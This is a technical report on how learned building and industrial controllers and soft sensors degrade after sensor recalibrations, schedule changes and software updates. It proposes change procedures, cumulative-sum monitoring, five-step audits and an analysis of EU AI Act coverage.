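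Mismatched units are another risk. When Luo and colleagues examined the data from their first site, they found sensors whose units differed from those of the limits. Suppose an update switches the pipe temperature from Fahrenheit to Celsius but leaves the upper limit at 45. Water at 59 °F now reads as 15 and passes. Chilled water will never reach 45 °C, so the limit no longer works. The team turned the faults it found at the first site into a checklist, which made checking the second site's data much quicker. Running a similar checklist after every software update would be sensible.

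Software changes can also slightly alter the effect of a controller's action, even when every sensor reads as before. During the live experiment, engineers several times changed the program that turned the controller's actions into commands for the equipment.

A building's opening hours may change without an engineer being involved. Luo and colleagues point out that cooling demand in a commercial building can change frequently with the number of people inside, while in a Google data centre it is fairly stable. Suppose a shopping centre with 90 days of logs starts opening at 8 am instead of 10 am. Ten days later, 90 of the 100 logged days still show a nearly empty building at 8 am, and the controller may start the cooling too late. The best correction is to give the controller the opening hours as a declared input, because there is no sensor error to subtract.

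### How industrial estimators degrade

Chemical plants and refineries have kept learned models in service for much longer. They use soft sensors, models that estimate a quantity such as a product's composition from readings that are easier to take. A soft sensor stands in for an instrument and does not choose actions, though its estimates often feed a controller. Its errors are easier to see than a controller's because a laboratory test usually gives the true value some hours later.

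Kano and Ogawa, in *The State of the Art in Advanced Chemical Process Control in Japan*, report a 2009 survey of 439 soft sensors. Most used linear regression, and only three used neural networks. The problem engineers named most often, in 29% of answers, was loss of accuracy as the plant's characteristics changed. Only 7% of answers cited models that were inaccurate from the start.

One of Kano and Ogawa's cases resembles the retraining illustration. At a petrochemical plant in Oita, Japan, a soft sensor estimated the concentration of aromatic compounds in cracked gasoline. The laboratory usually analysed a sample once a day, and each result updated the model. Around day 100 the pressure of a compressor changed, and from then on the estimates were biased despite the updates. According to Kano and Ogawa, models that update step by step like this cannot cope with abrupt changes. On the same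 300 days of plant data, a different method reduced the typical error from 1.33 to 0.90 percentage points. For each estimate, it built a small new model from past records in which the variables were related in much the same way as at that moment.

When a soft sensor and an instrument disagree, engineers tend to assume that the soft sensor is wrong. But the instrument may be at fault, for example because its sample line is blocked. As with the two chiller-plant thermometers, the disagreement alone doesn't show which reading is wrong.

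Engineers can maintain a soft sensor by retraining it on recent data, but *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* (2024) describes a simpler method, bias updating, as more popular. Bias updating shifts the model's output closer to the laboratory results. It is quick and needs little data, but it corrects only a constant error. For example, if a sensor's error grows with temperature, the estimate will be right near the conditions of the last laboratory test and wrong elsewhere.

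Simpler models may need less correction when conditions change. *Data-based Design of Inferential Sensors for Petrochemical Industry* (2021) compares six advanced soft sensors, with 5 to 11 inputs each, against a three-input reference model, using data from a unit that cracks heavy oil. When the data was split at random, the advanced models were more accurate, with typical errors of 0.104 to 0.110, compared with 0.121 for the reference model. Towards the end of the test period, the unit's operating conditions seemed to change considerably, and all the advanced models drifted away from the measurements while the three-input model still performed well. This is one episode at one unit, but it supports the chiller-plant team's decision to accept a larger error on logged data in return for fewer inputs.

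More recent methods keep a stable model and add small corrections. *Streaming Virtual Metrology via Lightweight Adaptation under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents one for chip manufacturing, where models estimate measurements that are slow or expensive to take on each wafer. The paper attributes abrupt shifts in manufacturing data to maintenance, process adjustments and sensor calibration drift. The main model stays fixed while two small add-ons update after every wafer. On later data held back from development, this method beat the strongest competitor by 6.1% on one dataset and 10.1% on the other, averaged over three performance measures.

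These tests assumed that the true measurement arrives after every prediction, but Choi and colleagues acknowledge that factories typically measure only a sample of wafers. The problem is worse in buildings, where a thermometer can show that the water is too warm but no measurement shows which setpoint would have used the least energy.

In *Open-Ended Scenario Reasoning for Specialist Model Adaptation* (Zong, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a language model reads shift logs and maintenance records at the start of each new operating period. It judges whether the soft sensor's error is more likely to come from a constant offset, a change of scale, a different load, a faster or slower response, or a changed relationship between the model's output and the true value. A separate program combines this judgement with process data and applies a limited correction, which it reduces or drops if the evidence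 is unclear. The original model is unchanged, so the plant does not have to validate it again.

In tests on a mineral-thickening process and a penicillin-fermentation dataset, this method reduced the average error by more than 20% where conditions had shifted substantially. Zong and colleagues have not yet tested it in long production runs, and the method depends on usable records. If a work order reads only "thermometer fixed", neither the software nor a human reader can tell which thermometer was wrong, in which direction or by how much.

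### Why good repairs escape review

Plants that handle dangerous chemicals have to review changes before making them. *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, a rule from the US workplace-safety regulator OSHA, requires a written procedure that covers the technical basis for a change, its effect on safety and health, any new operating instructions, how long the change will last and who must authorise it. The rule doesn't cover most buildings, but it is a useful model for them.

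The rule exempts "replacements in kind", defined as replacements that satisfy the design specification. A new thermometer of the same type qualifies, and a recalibration does not replace anything. The exemption is reasonable for a rule-based controller, because the engineer who wrote the rules assumed that the plant would match its specification. A learned controller adapts to the plant as it actually was, including errors that no specification mentions. A repair that brings the plant closer to its specification is therefore unlikely to get a review, even though it may take the plant further from the conditions in the controller's log.

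The rule also leaves out contractors whose work does not influence process safety, such as cleaners. But if a ventilation controller has learned to treat the cleaners' arrival as the start of the day, changing their shift alters the controller's inputs.

A site can close this gap by keeping a short list of the sensors and schedules that the controller has been shown to depend on, and treating any work on them as a change that needs review. Some of this paperwork already exists, because OSHA requires a record of each sensor inspection with the date, the inspector's name, the serial number, a description of the work and the results. Recording readings from before and after the work would add only a line or two to it.

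### Who has to tell whom

Sculley and colleagues, writing about software services at Google, describe almost exactly the thermometer problem. A model is trained on a miscalibrated input, someone silently corrects the input, and the model's behaviour suddenly changes. They associate the danger with separate ownership, because the people who maintain the input can change it at any time without consulting the people who maintain the model. In a building, one contractor may maintain the thermometers and another the building management system, while a vendor runs the model and the tenants set the hours. Road repairs are even harder to coordinate, because a highway agency cannot know whom to tell.

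*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies in six other countries, warns that changes to a production process can make a model perform worse. It tells owners to define the responsibilities of the AI system's manufacturer, the equipment supplier and any integrator. It also says vendors should disclose any sign that their AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. For a recalibration, the site has to notify the vendor.

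It is simplest to have one person at the site, probably the plant operator, who receives every notice and passes it on.

| Who knows about the change | What they should report | Who needs to hear, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Maintenance technician | The sensor, the time of the work, readings before and after | Plant operator and developer, before the work |
| Building management system contractor | New names, units, software versions | Developer, before the update |
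| Tenant or facility manager | New hours, new use of a room | Plant operator, as soon as somebody decides |
| Developer | A new model version, or a setpoint that regularly differs from the measured result | Plant operator and maintenance staff, the same week |
| Plant operator | Limits on the controller, and when they end | Everyone above |

The developer's row is easy to overlook. When the chiller-plant controller began setting 47 °F to get 45 °F, the change in effect revealed a faulty thermometer. That fault justifies a work order even if the controller compensates well, because the rule-based controller and the people who read the display still depend on the thermometer.

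### A procedure for changes

The steps below use the chiller's thermometer as the example. They combine the sources' advice with common sense, and no field trial has tested the procedure as a whole.

1. Notify the plant operator and the developer before the work starts. If the repair is urgent, switch to the rule-based controller first and send the notice afterwards.

2. Record paired readings before and after the work. Run one chiller, and note its thermometer, the pipe's thermometer and a calibrated reference thermometer at the same moment. Do this at two water temperatures, such as 42 °F and 50 °F, because a single temperature cannot distinguish a constant offset from an error that grows. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues note that checking a faulty sensor against others at the same instant presupposes redundant sensors, so a site with only one has to bring its own reference.

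3. Limit the controller's authority over the affected action. The rule-based controller can take over the chillers' setpoints for a few days while the learned controller goes on choosing the settings for pumps and cooling towers.

4. Rerun the tests that involve the changed sensor. Here the main one is to ask the model what pipe temperature a 45 °F setpoint will produce. If it still predicts 43 °F, the developer should correct the log, retrain the model and repeat the test.

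5. Compare the model's predictions with the measured pipe temperature for several days, including at least one hot day if the season allows. The learned controller can compute its own setpoints in the meantime without carrying them out.

6. Restore the controller's authority in stages, for example by first letting it move the setpoint no more than 1 °F from the rule-based value. Keep the previous model and the date of the repair on file, so that later retraining treats the old records correctly.

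CISA advises owners to keep a record of a known good state and to set thresholds for returning to non-AI control. Both are easier to agree on before a repair than afterward, when people may disagree about whether the plant is running badly.

If the controller has to keep running and retraining will take weeks, software can reproduce the old calibration. Sculley and colleagues suggest keeping a frozen version of an input until somebody has fully checked the new one. For the chiller, the building management system would add 2 °F to the corrected reading before passing it to the learned controller, and subtract 2 °F from the setpoint the controller returns. An output of 47 °F would then reach the chiller as 45 °F. Converting only the reading would leave the real setpoint at 47 °F. The patch needs an expiry date and a named owner, because a technician who finds it two years later may well mistake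 it for a fault and remove it.

A site can reserve the full six-step procedure for changes to sensors that produced a large response in the commissioning tests, and for any change that affects people's safety. For other changes, including those to most thermometers, recording the readings before and after is probably enough.

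## Monitoring and auditing a controller in service

A change procedure works only if somebody reports the change. Tenants alter their hours without telling the plant operator, and thermometers drift without a technician touching them, so a site also needs software that monitors the plant continuously. Monitoring can reveal that the controller relies on a feature only after that feature has changed. To find the reliance earlier, somebody has to audit the controller by reviewing its records and retesting it.

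Monitoring and auditing both require good logs. CISA advises owners to record timestamped inputs and outputs for every AI component and any equipment that depends on it.

### A cumulative-sum alarm on two thermometers

When the technician in the earlier example corrects the chiller's thermometer, the difference between its reading and the pipe thermometer's drops from 2 °F to zero. An alarm on single readings could catch the drop, but if its limit is tight enough to do so, it may also go off whenever one reading is noisy. A cumulative sum keeps a running total of each reading's deviation from the expected value, so a small change soon stands out if it persists.

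Let x be how far the difference has moved from its usual value. Each new reading updates the sum S:

new S = max(0, old S + x − k), with an alarm when S > h.

The allowance k is the largest deviation that does not raise S. JMP, a statistics program, sets k by default to half the shift the user wants to detect, or 1 °F for a 2 °F jump. Suppose the alarm level h is 2.5 °F. If we ignore noise, x is 2 °F at every reading after the repair, so S rises to 1, 2 and then 3 °F, and the alarm sounds on the third reading. With a reading every five minutes, the alarm sounds at most 15 minutes after the repair.

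In general, a steady change of size J sets off the alarm at the first reading n for which

n × (J − k) > h.

| Steady change | Reading that sets off the alarm | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|
| 4 °F | 1st | 5 minutes |
| 2 °F | 3rd | 15 minutes |
| 1.5 °F | 6th | 30 minutes |
| 1.1 °F | 26th | 2 hours 10 minutes |
| 1 °F or less | Never | – |

A second sum with the signs reversed watches for changes in the other direction. Both work only while a single chiller is running.

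The choice of "usual value" determines what the alarm detects. A usual difference of 2 °F lets it detect the repair. Had the value been zero, the difference two correct thermometers should show, the alarm would have sounded within 15 minutes of the start of the first day and exposed the original fault.

Software should not update the usual value automatically, because the updates can hide a slow drift. If a thermometer drifts by 0.1 °F a month and the usual value is fixed, the deviation passes the 1 °F allowance after ten months and the alarm sounds a little over two days later. If the software instead uses the average of the previous 30 days as the usual value, the deviation stays near 0.05 °F and the alarm never sounds.

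Noise in the readings will sometimes set off the alarm when nothing has changed. The documentation for SAS, another statistics package, describes choosing k and h by the average run length, the expected number of readings before an alarm. This should be long when nothing has changed and short after a shift. A worked example in the textbook chapter *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* uses an allowance of half a standard deviation and an alarm level of five, which gives an average of 465 readings between false alarms. That may suit a factory that takes a few samples a day, but at one reading every five minutes it means a false alarm every 39 hours, or about 226 a year. If the thermometers change twice a year, fewer than one alarm in a hundred is genuine.

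CISA recommends this comparison between false alarms and the base rate of true ones, and warns that bad alarms distract operators and can cause needless downtime. The 1 °F and 2.5 °F settings perform better if the thermometers are steady. If the difference between the thermometers' readings has a standard deviation of 1 °F, a false alarm occurs about every 30 hours. If the standard deviation is 0.5 °F, false alarms almost disappear, provided that each reading's error is independent of the last.

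Errors five minutes apart often aren't independent, so it is safer to run the alarm over a year of old logs and count how often it sounds. iTeh Standards' *Control charts* describes an international standard for cumulative-sum charts that covers both this retrospective use and live monitoring. A genuine alarm should prompt someone to check the thermometers and work orders, but it doesn't need to shut anything down.

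### When every input looks normal

Operators can use the same sum to track the model's prediction errors, such as the gap between predicted and measured pipe temperature, and how often the learned controller disagrees with the rule-based one. A sensor frozen at an ordinary value needs a separate check.

Alarms on individual inputs can miss a timetable change. Suppose, as in the earlier subway example, that trains arrive whenever the last digit of the platform clock is zero, and the controller starts the fans at that moment. The train company then shifts every train by five minutes. The clock still keeps good time and shows each digit for a tenth of the day, and the same number of trains carry the same number of people. Each input has the same average and extremes as before, so none of the alarms sound, but passengers now wait five minutes for the fans.

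The new timetable changes how crowd size relates to the time of day without changing the clock, so an alarm can detect the change only if something measures the crowd. Even a sensor too noisy to run the fans can serve this purpose. In the platform example, the clock-based guess has a typical error of 20 people and the sensor one of 60, so the difference between them typically varies by about 63. Suppose the new timetable makes the guess 60 people too high. With the textbook settings and noise ignored, a cumulative sum on the difference triggers the alarm at the 12th reading, after an hour.

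### Measuring outcomes independently

The most dependable check is to measure what the owner wants, such as fresh air on the platform or a comfortable room, with an instrument whose readings never reach the controller. The instrument also has to fail for different reasons than the controller's own sensors. In the earlier hospital ward example, a dashboard fed by the self-correcting carbon dioxide sensor would show the ward meeting its target every day, but a technician with a calibrated portable meter would find the 200 ppm error.

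CISA suggests training staff to check AI outputs against alternative sensors, including their own senses. A simple way to do this is to log complaints by room and hour, though this works poorly at night or in plant rooms, where there may be nobody to complain.

Energy is harder, because no meter shows how much a better setpoint would have saved. One answer is to hand the plant back to the rule-based controller for one randomly chosen day in every fortnight. Suppose that daily energy use, corrected for the weather, varies by 8%, and that the learned controller saves 10%. (The numbers are invented.) After three months, with about six rule-based days and 85 learned ones, the uncertainty in the measured saving is

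8 × √(1/6 + 1/85) ≈ 3.4 percentage points,

so the owner can tell whether most of the saving is still there. After a year the uncertainty falls to 1.6 points. The test costs 26 days of lost savings, or about 0.7% of the annual energy use. It also gives the operators regular practice with the fallback, which matters because CISA warns that staff who lean on AI can lose the skills to run equipment without it.

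Outcome monitoring detects harm only after it has started. With a chiller, the delay may waste a few days of electricity. On a crowded platform, where the delay could endanger people, the independent sensor should raise an alarm and also start the fans directly while its reading is still well below the dangerous level.

### An audit in five steps

The steps below are ordered so that each one guides the next. Nobody has tested this proposed order as a whole, but field evidence from earlier cases supports some of its parts.

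The auditor begins with the site inventory, which lists the controller's declared inputs, the sensors that supply them, the site's schedules and the equipment that receives the commands. Warming a thermometer by hand and watching which reading changes gives better evidence than the list, which proves little on its own. A similarly simple test would have exposed the mislabelled sensor in the Californian carbon dioxide survey.

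If the auditor tests 20 of 200 sensors and finds every label correct, a dozen of the other labels could easily still be wrong. The check has a 95% chance of finding a wrong label only if at least 27 of the 200 are wrong. Even an inventory with every label correct can omit the seating plan. CISA also advises owners to demand a software bill of materials, a list of the components inside the vendor's product. That list would identify the model but not which patterns at the site it had learned.

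Next, the auditor matches maintenance records to changes in behaviour. For each repair, the auditor compares the readings and setpoints before and after. For each abrupt change in the logs, which a cumulative sum can locate, the auditor looks for a repair. Timing alone is weak evidence. If a site has 40 work orders a year on random dates, an unrelated change has about a 28% chance of falling within three days after one of them. The match becomes convincing when direction and size also agree, for example when a thermometer's reading drops by 2 °F and the learned setpoint then slides from 47 °F to 45 °F over several weeks of retraining.

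Finding no such match is reassuring only if somebody has repaired something. No manager in the Californian buildings reported calibrating a carbon dioxide sensor, so an audit there could have matched every record perfectly without showing how a controller would respond to a recalibration.

The third step is to examine overrides and fallbacks. These records can point to data faults that the sensor logs don't show, as some disengagements at the chiller plants did. The auditor should calculate rates, since totals can mislead. Suppose operators overrode the platform's fans 12 times in a year, six of them on the ten nights with concerts. They stepped in about 35 times as often on a concert night as on any other, and may have been compensating for a controller that follows the timetable.

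A year with no overrides may mean that the controller did well, that nobody was watching, or that the operators thought they weren't allowed to intervene. The auditor can usually find out which by talking privately with the night shift. The auditor should also trigger the fallback and check its workload in its busiest hour. The average workload of Waymo's confirmation staff, for example, would have revealed little about their workload during a citywide power cut.

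The auditor then reruns the intervention tests from handover on the version of the model now in service and compares the size of each response with the size recorded at handover. If moving the clock by three hours shifted the fans' start time by two minutes at handover and now shifts it by 40 minutes, the controller has come to rely on the clock since then.

A pass applies only to the features and the version tested. For a controller that retrains nightly, the auditor can run the same tests on the last 30 versions. If the response to the clock stayed between one and three minutes in all of them, tomorrow's version will probably behave similarly. If it ranged from zero to 40 minutes, last night's pass is very little evidence of how tomorrow's version will behave.

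Finally, the auditor should pick a sample of rare days deliberately, because a random sample of 20 days from a year has only a 16% chance of including any of three concert nights. The auditor can get the dates of concerts, strikes and closures from sources outside the plant, then compare what the controller did with independent measurements from those days. Even if the controller handled all three concerts well, its failure rate on such nights could still be as high as 63%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

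### Who should audit, and with what access

Each party at a site has a reason to interpret some of these records favourably, or lacks some of the relevant information.

| Step | Access the auditor needs | Whose account is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | The site, the vendor's list of inputs, the building management system's list of sensors | The vendor's, as it may never have visited |
| Maintenance records | Work orders, calibration sheets, raw logs | The maintenance contractor's, whose own work is in question |
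| Overrides and fallbacks | Alarm and switching logs, private interviews with operators | The manager's, who may have discouraged overrides |
| Intervention tests | The present model, archived versions, some time on the live plant | The developer's, who knows which tests the model passes |
| Rare days | At least a year of logs, event dates, independent meter readings | The owner's, who may explain away the bad days as exceptional |

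The auditor should choose the tests and dates without telling the developer in advance. Otherwise the developer could retrain the model on the known tests, perhaps with good intentions, and leave similar dependencies on incidental features in place. An in-house engineer from another site can do most of this work. For a system that protects people, the auditor should come from outside the companies that built, sold or run it.

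Vendors may object to handing over a model that contains their trade secrets. Query access, which lets the auditor submit inputs and receive the controller's actions without seeing the model's internals, is usually enough. The auditor then has to confirm that the vendor is answering with the version that runs the plant, for example by resubmitting a day of logged inputs and checking that the answers exactly match that day's logged actions. If the controller experiments at random, as the chiller-plant controller sometimes did, those experiments would need to be switched off or marked in the log.

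It is best to secure this access before buying. CISA recommends contracts that require vendors to detail their AI features explicitly and let operators control when to disable them, and says that cloud contracts should cover audit capabilities. For security audits, it accepts proof that the vendor has carried out its own. That may be reasonable for routine security work, but a vendor's general audit is unlikely to uncover a dependence on one building's cleaning shift.

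EU law already gives regulators something close to the access an auditor would want, but mostly for other kinds of AI. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, lets the AI Office order companies to give access to their systems, explain them and keep data. The office can also appoint independent auditors. Its jurisdiction mainly covers systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or group, and systems within very large online platforms and search engines, so it would not normally include a chiller controller trained on its own plant's logs.

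### Which controllers the EU AI Act covers

The heaviest duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. These include AI intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI safety components in certain regulated products, they apply from 2 August 2028. For machinery, the EU will write equivalent requirements into its machinery law, also by August 2028.

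*Critical Infrastructure*, a page on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk site, gives examples of what falls into each category.

| System | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Monitors traffic and adjusts traffic lights | Yes |
| Analyses traffic flow but doesn't directly trigger changes | No |
| Acts as a pressure sensor in a drinking-water network | Yes |
| Controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre | Yes |
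| Forecasts electricity demand to optimise the grid | No |
| Forecasts grid imbalances, for example every 15 minutes | No |

By this reading, software that only recommends signal timings, such as Google's Green Light, may well be excluded. More surprisingly, the European Commission excludes the imbalance forecasting system in the last row because its link to harm is indirect, while accepting that a faulty forecast could mislead market players and affect grid stability. Forecasts that relied on the day of the week and went wrong in the 2020 lockdowns would presumably be excluded too. The Commission says its examples are not exhaustive and may change.

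The examples come from draft guidelines on which the Commission consulted until 23 June 2026. According to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, the draft also requires the operator to be a designated "critical entity" under a separate EU directive. A controller that is high-risk at one water company could therefore be unregulated at a smaller one nearby.

The amended Act counts a component as a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure endangers them. According to the preamble, systems meant solely for performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation or convenience have no safety function. Most of the controllers described so far are sold to save energy. The owner of an energy-saving fan controller could argue that the controller is exempt, and a regulator could reply that people may suffocate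 if it fails. Underground railways are not on the list of critical infrastructure, but McCann FitzGerald gives rail systems as an example of regulated products whose AI could be covered by the other route.

A high-risk system already in service before the rules start to apply is exempt unless its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. That deadline should matter to cities that run their own traffic signals. The exemption covers the type and model, so a vendor that lawfully installed one unit in time can keep installing identical ones. Nightly retraining changes a controller's behavior, but arguably not its design. Two units of identical design may also rely on quite different features once each has learned from its own site.

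### Whether compliance would reveal a reliance

The Act's requirement on training data could even work against detection. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 10* requires datasets to reflect the particular setting in which the system will operate. This is sensible in general, and logs from the controller's own building satisfy it very well, but they also contain that building's coincidences. A developer could therefore meet the requirement in full and still train a controller that follows the platform clock.

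The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults or inconsistencies, including those in the environment, and mentions backup or fail-safe plans as one way to do this. A thorough developer might therefore test what happens when the clock stops, but could easily omit a test for a new timetable, because that is not an error or a fault.

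AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* requires operators to monitor the system according to the vendor's instructions, but the instructions can't cover a dependence that the vendor doesn't know about. If operators have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must report it and stop using the system. They must also make sure that any input data they control are relevant and representative, which gives them a reason to check the sensors.

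The same article requires operators to keep logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and at least six months. Six months of logs cannot cover both a full summer and a full winter, and may miss the August closure. An auditor who wants to compare this year's heatwave with last year's needs at least two years of logs.

Vendors also have a duty to monitor their systems, and of these provisions it is the most likely to reveal a controller's reliance on an incidental feature. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72* requires them to collect and analyse performance data, from operators or other sources, throughout a system's lifetime. These data will reveal a broken link after the event if they include independent measurements of the outcome, but may not if they come only from the controller's own sensors. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring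 plan, and it would help if the template mentioned independent instruments.

Technical standards are supposed to turn these general duties into specific tests, and a company that follows an officially published standard is presumed to comply with the law. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated on 21 October 2026, reports that only one such standard, on quality management, had appeared and that the rest were still in development. A quality-management standard can require a company to have a testing procedure without requiring that the procedure include moving the clock.

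The joint guidance from CISA and its partners is voluntary and applies to all operational technology, meaning the computer systems that run physical equipment. It comes closer than the Act to revealing a controller's reliance on incidental features, because it combines alternative sensors, records of a known good state, and thresholds for returning to non-AI control. Its worked example of monitoring is weaker because it uses statistical process control to look for outliers in the AI system's own predictions, and a controller that follows an outdated timetable may still produce ordinary predictions.

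The guidance also recommends limiting AI's active control of infrastructure without a human in the loop. This helps when a command looks strange, but an operator who also goes by the time of day would probably approve turning the fans off at a normally quiet hour. The agencies call it an open question whether tools that explain a model's decisions are adequate for this kind of equipment.

Existing standards offer little help with auditing for this kind of reliance. According to CISA, international AI standards mostly address office-type computing, and AI systems may not meet the strict safety certification that industrial sites require. The three technical documents it singles out, all from the European standards body ETSI, concern cybersecurity or the security of the data supply chain. A security audit checks whether somebody could tamper with the clock, but an auditor looking for reliance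 has to find out what the fans would do if somebody did, or if the station staff replaced it.

### Cost and disruption

Operators have good reason to complain about the cost. The European Union said it was amending the Act partly because compliance was a heavier burden than expected, and that keeping the original date risked significantly higher costs.

For a small site, a full audit may cost more than the controller saves. Suppose an audit takes six days at $1,500 a day, or $9,000 (these numbers are also invented). A plant that spends $500,000 a year on electricity and saves 10% can afford that every year or two. A shop that spends $20,000 saves only $2,000, so the controller wouldn't be worth running if it needed an annual audit. The owner might then go back to a rule-based schedule that wastes energy and has unexamined dependencies of its own.

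A chain of similar shops can share much of the monitoring and auditing. One team can run the model tests for every shop, and a local manager can check the inventory and keep the complaints log. The team can then visit a few shops in person, starting with those that have unusual hours or layouts. This saves a lot of money, but if the controllers retrain separately, the team still has to test each shop's version.

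Disruption is also a fair objection. Unplugging a sensor in a working hospital can cause the harm the audit is meant to prevent, and operators know better than a visiting auditor which hours are safe. Most tests can run on a copy of the model without touching the plant. The few live ones can wait for a planned shutdown or a quiet night, with the rule-based controller ready to take over. Some checks can't be postponed, though. If a controller manages the air supply for people underground, its owner should be able to show an independent measurement of that air for every day the controller has run.
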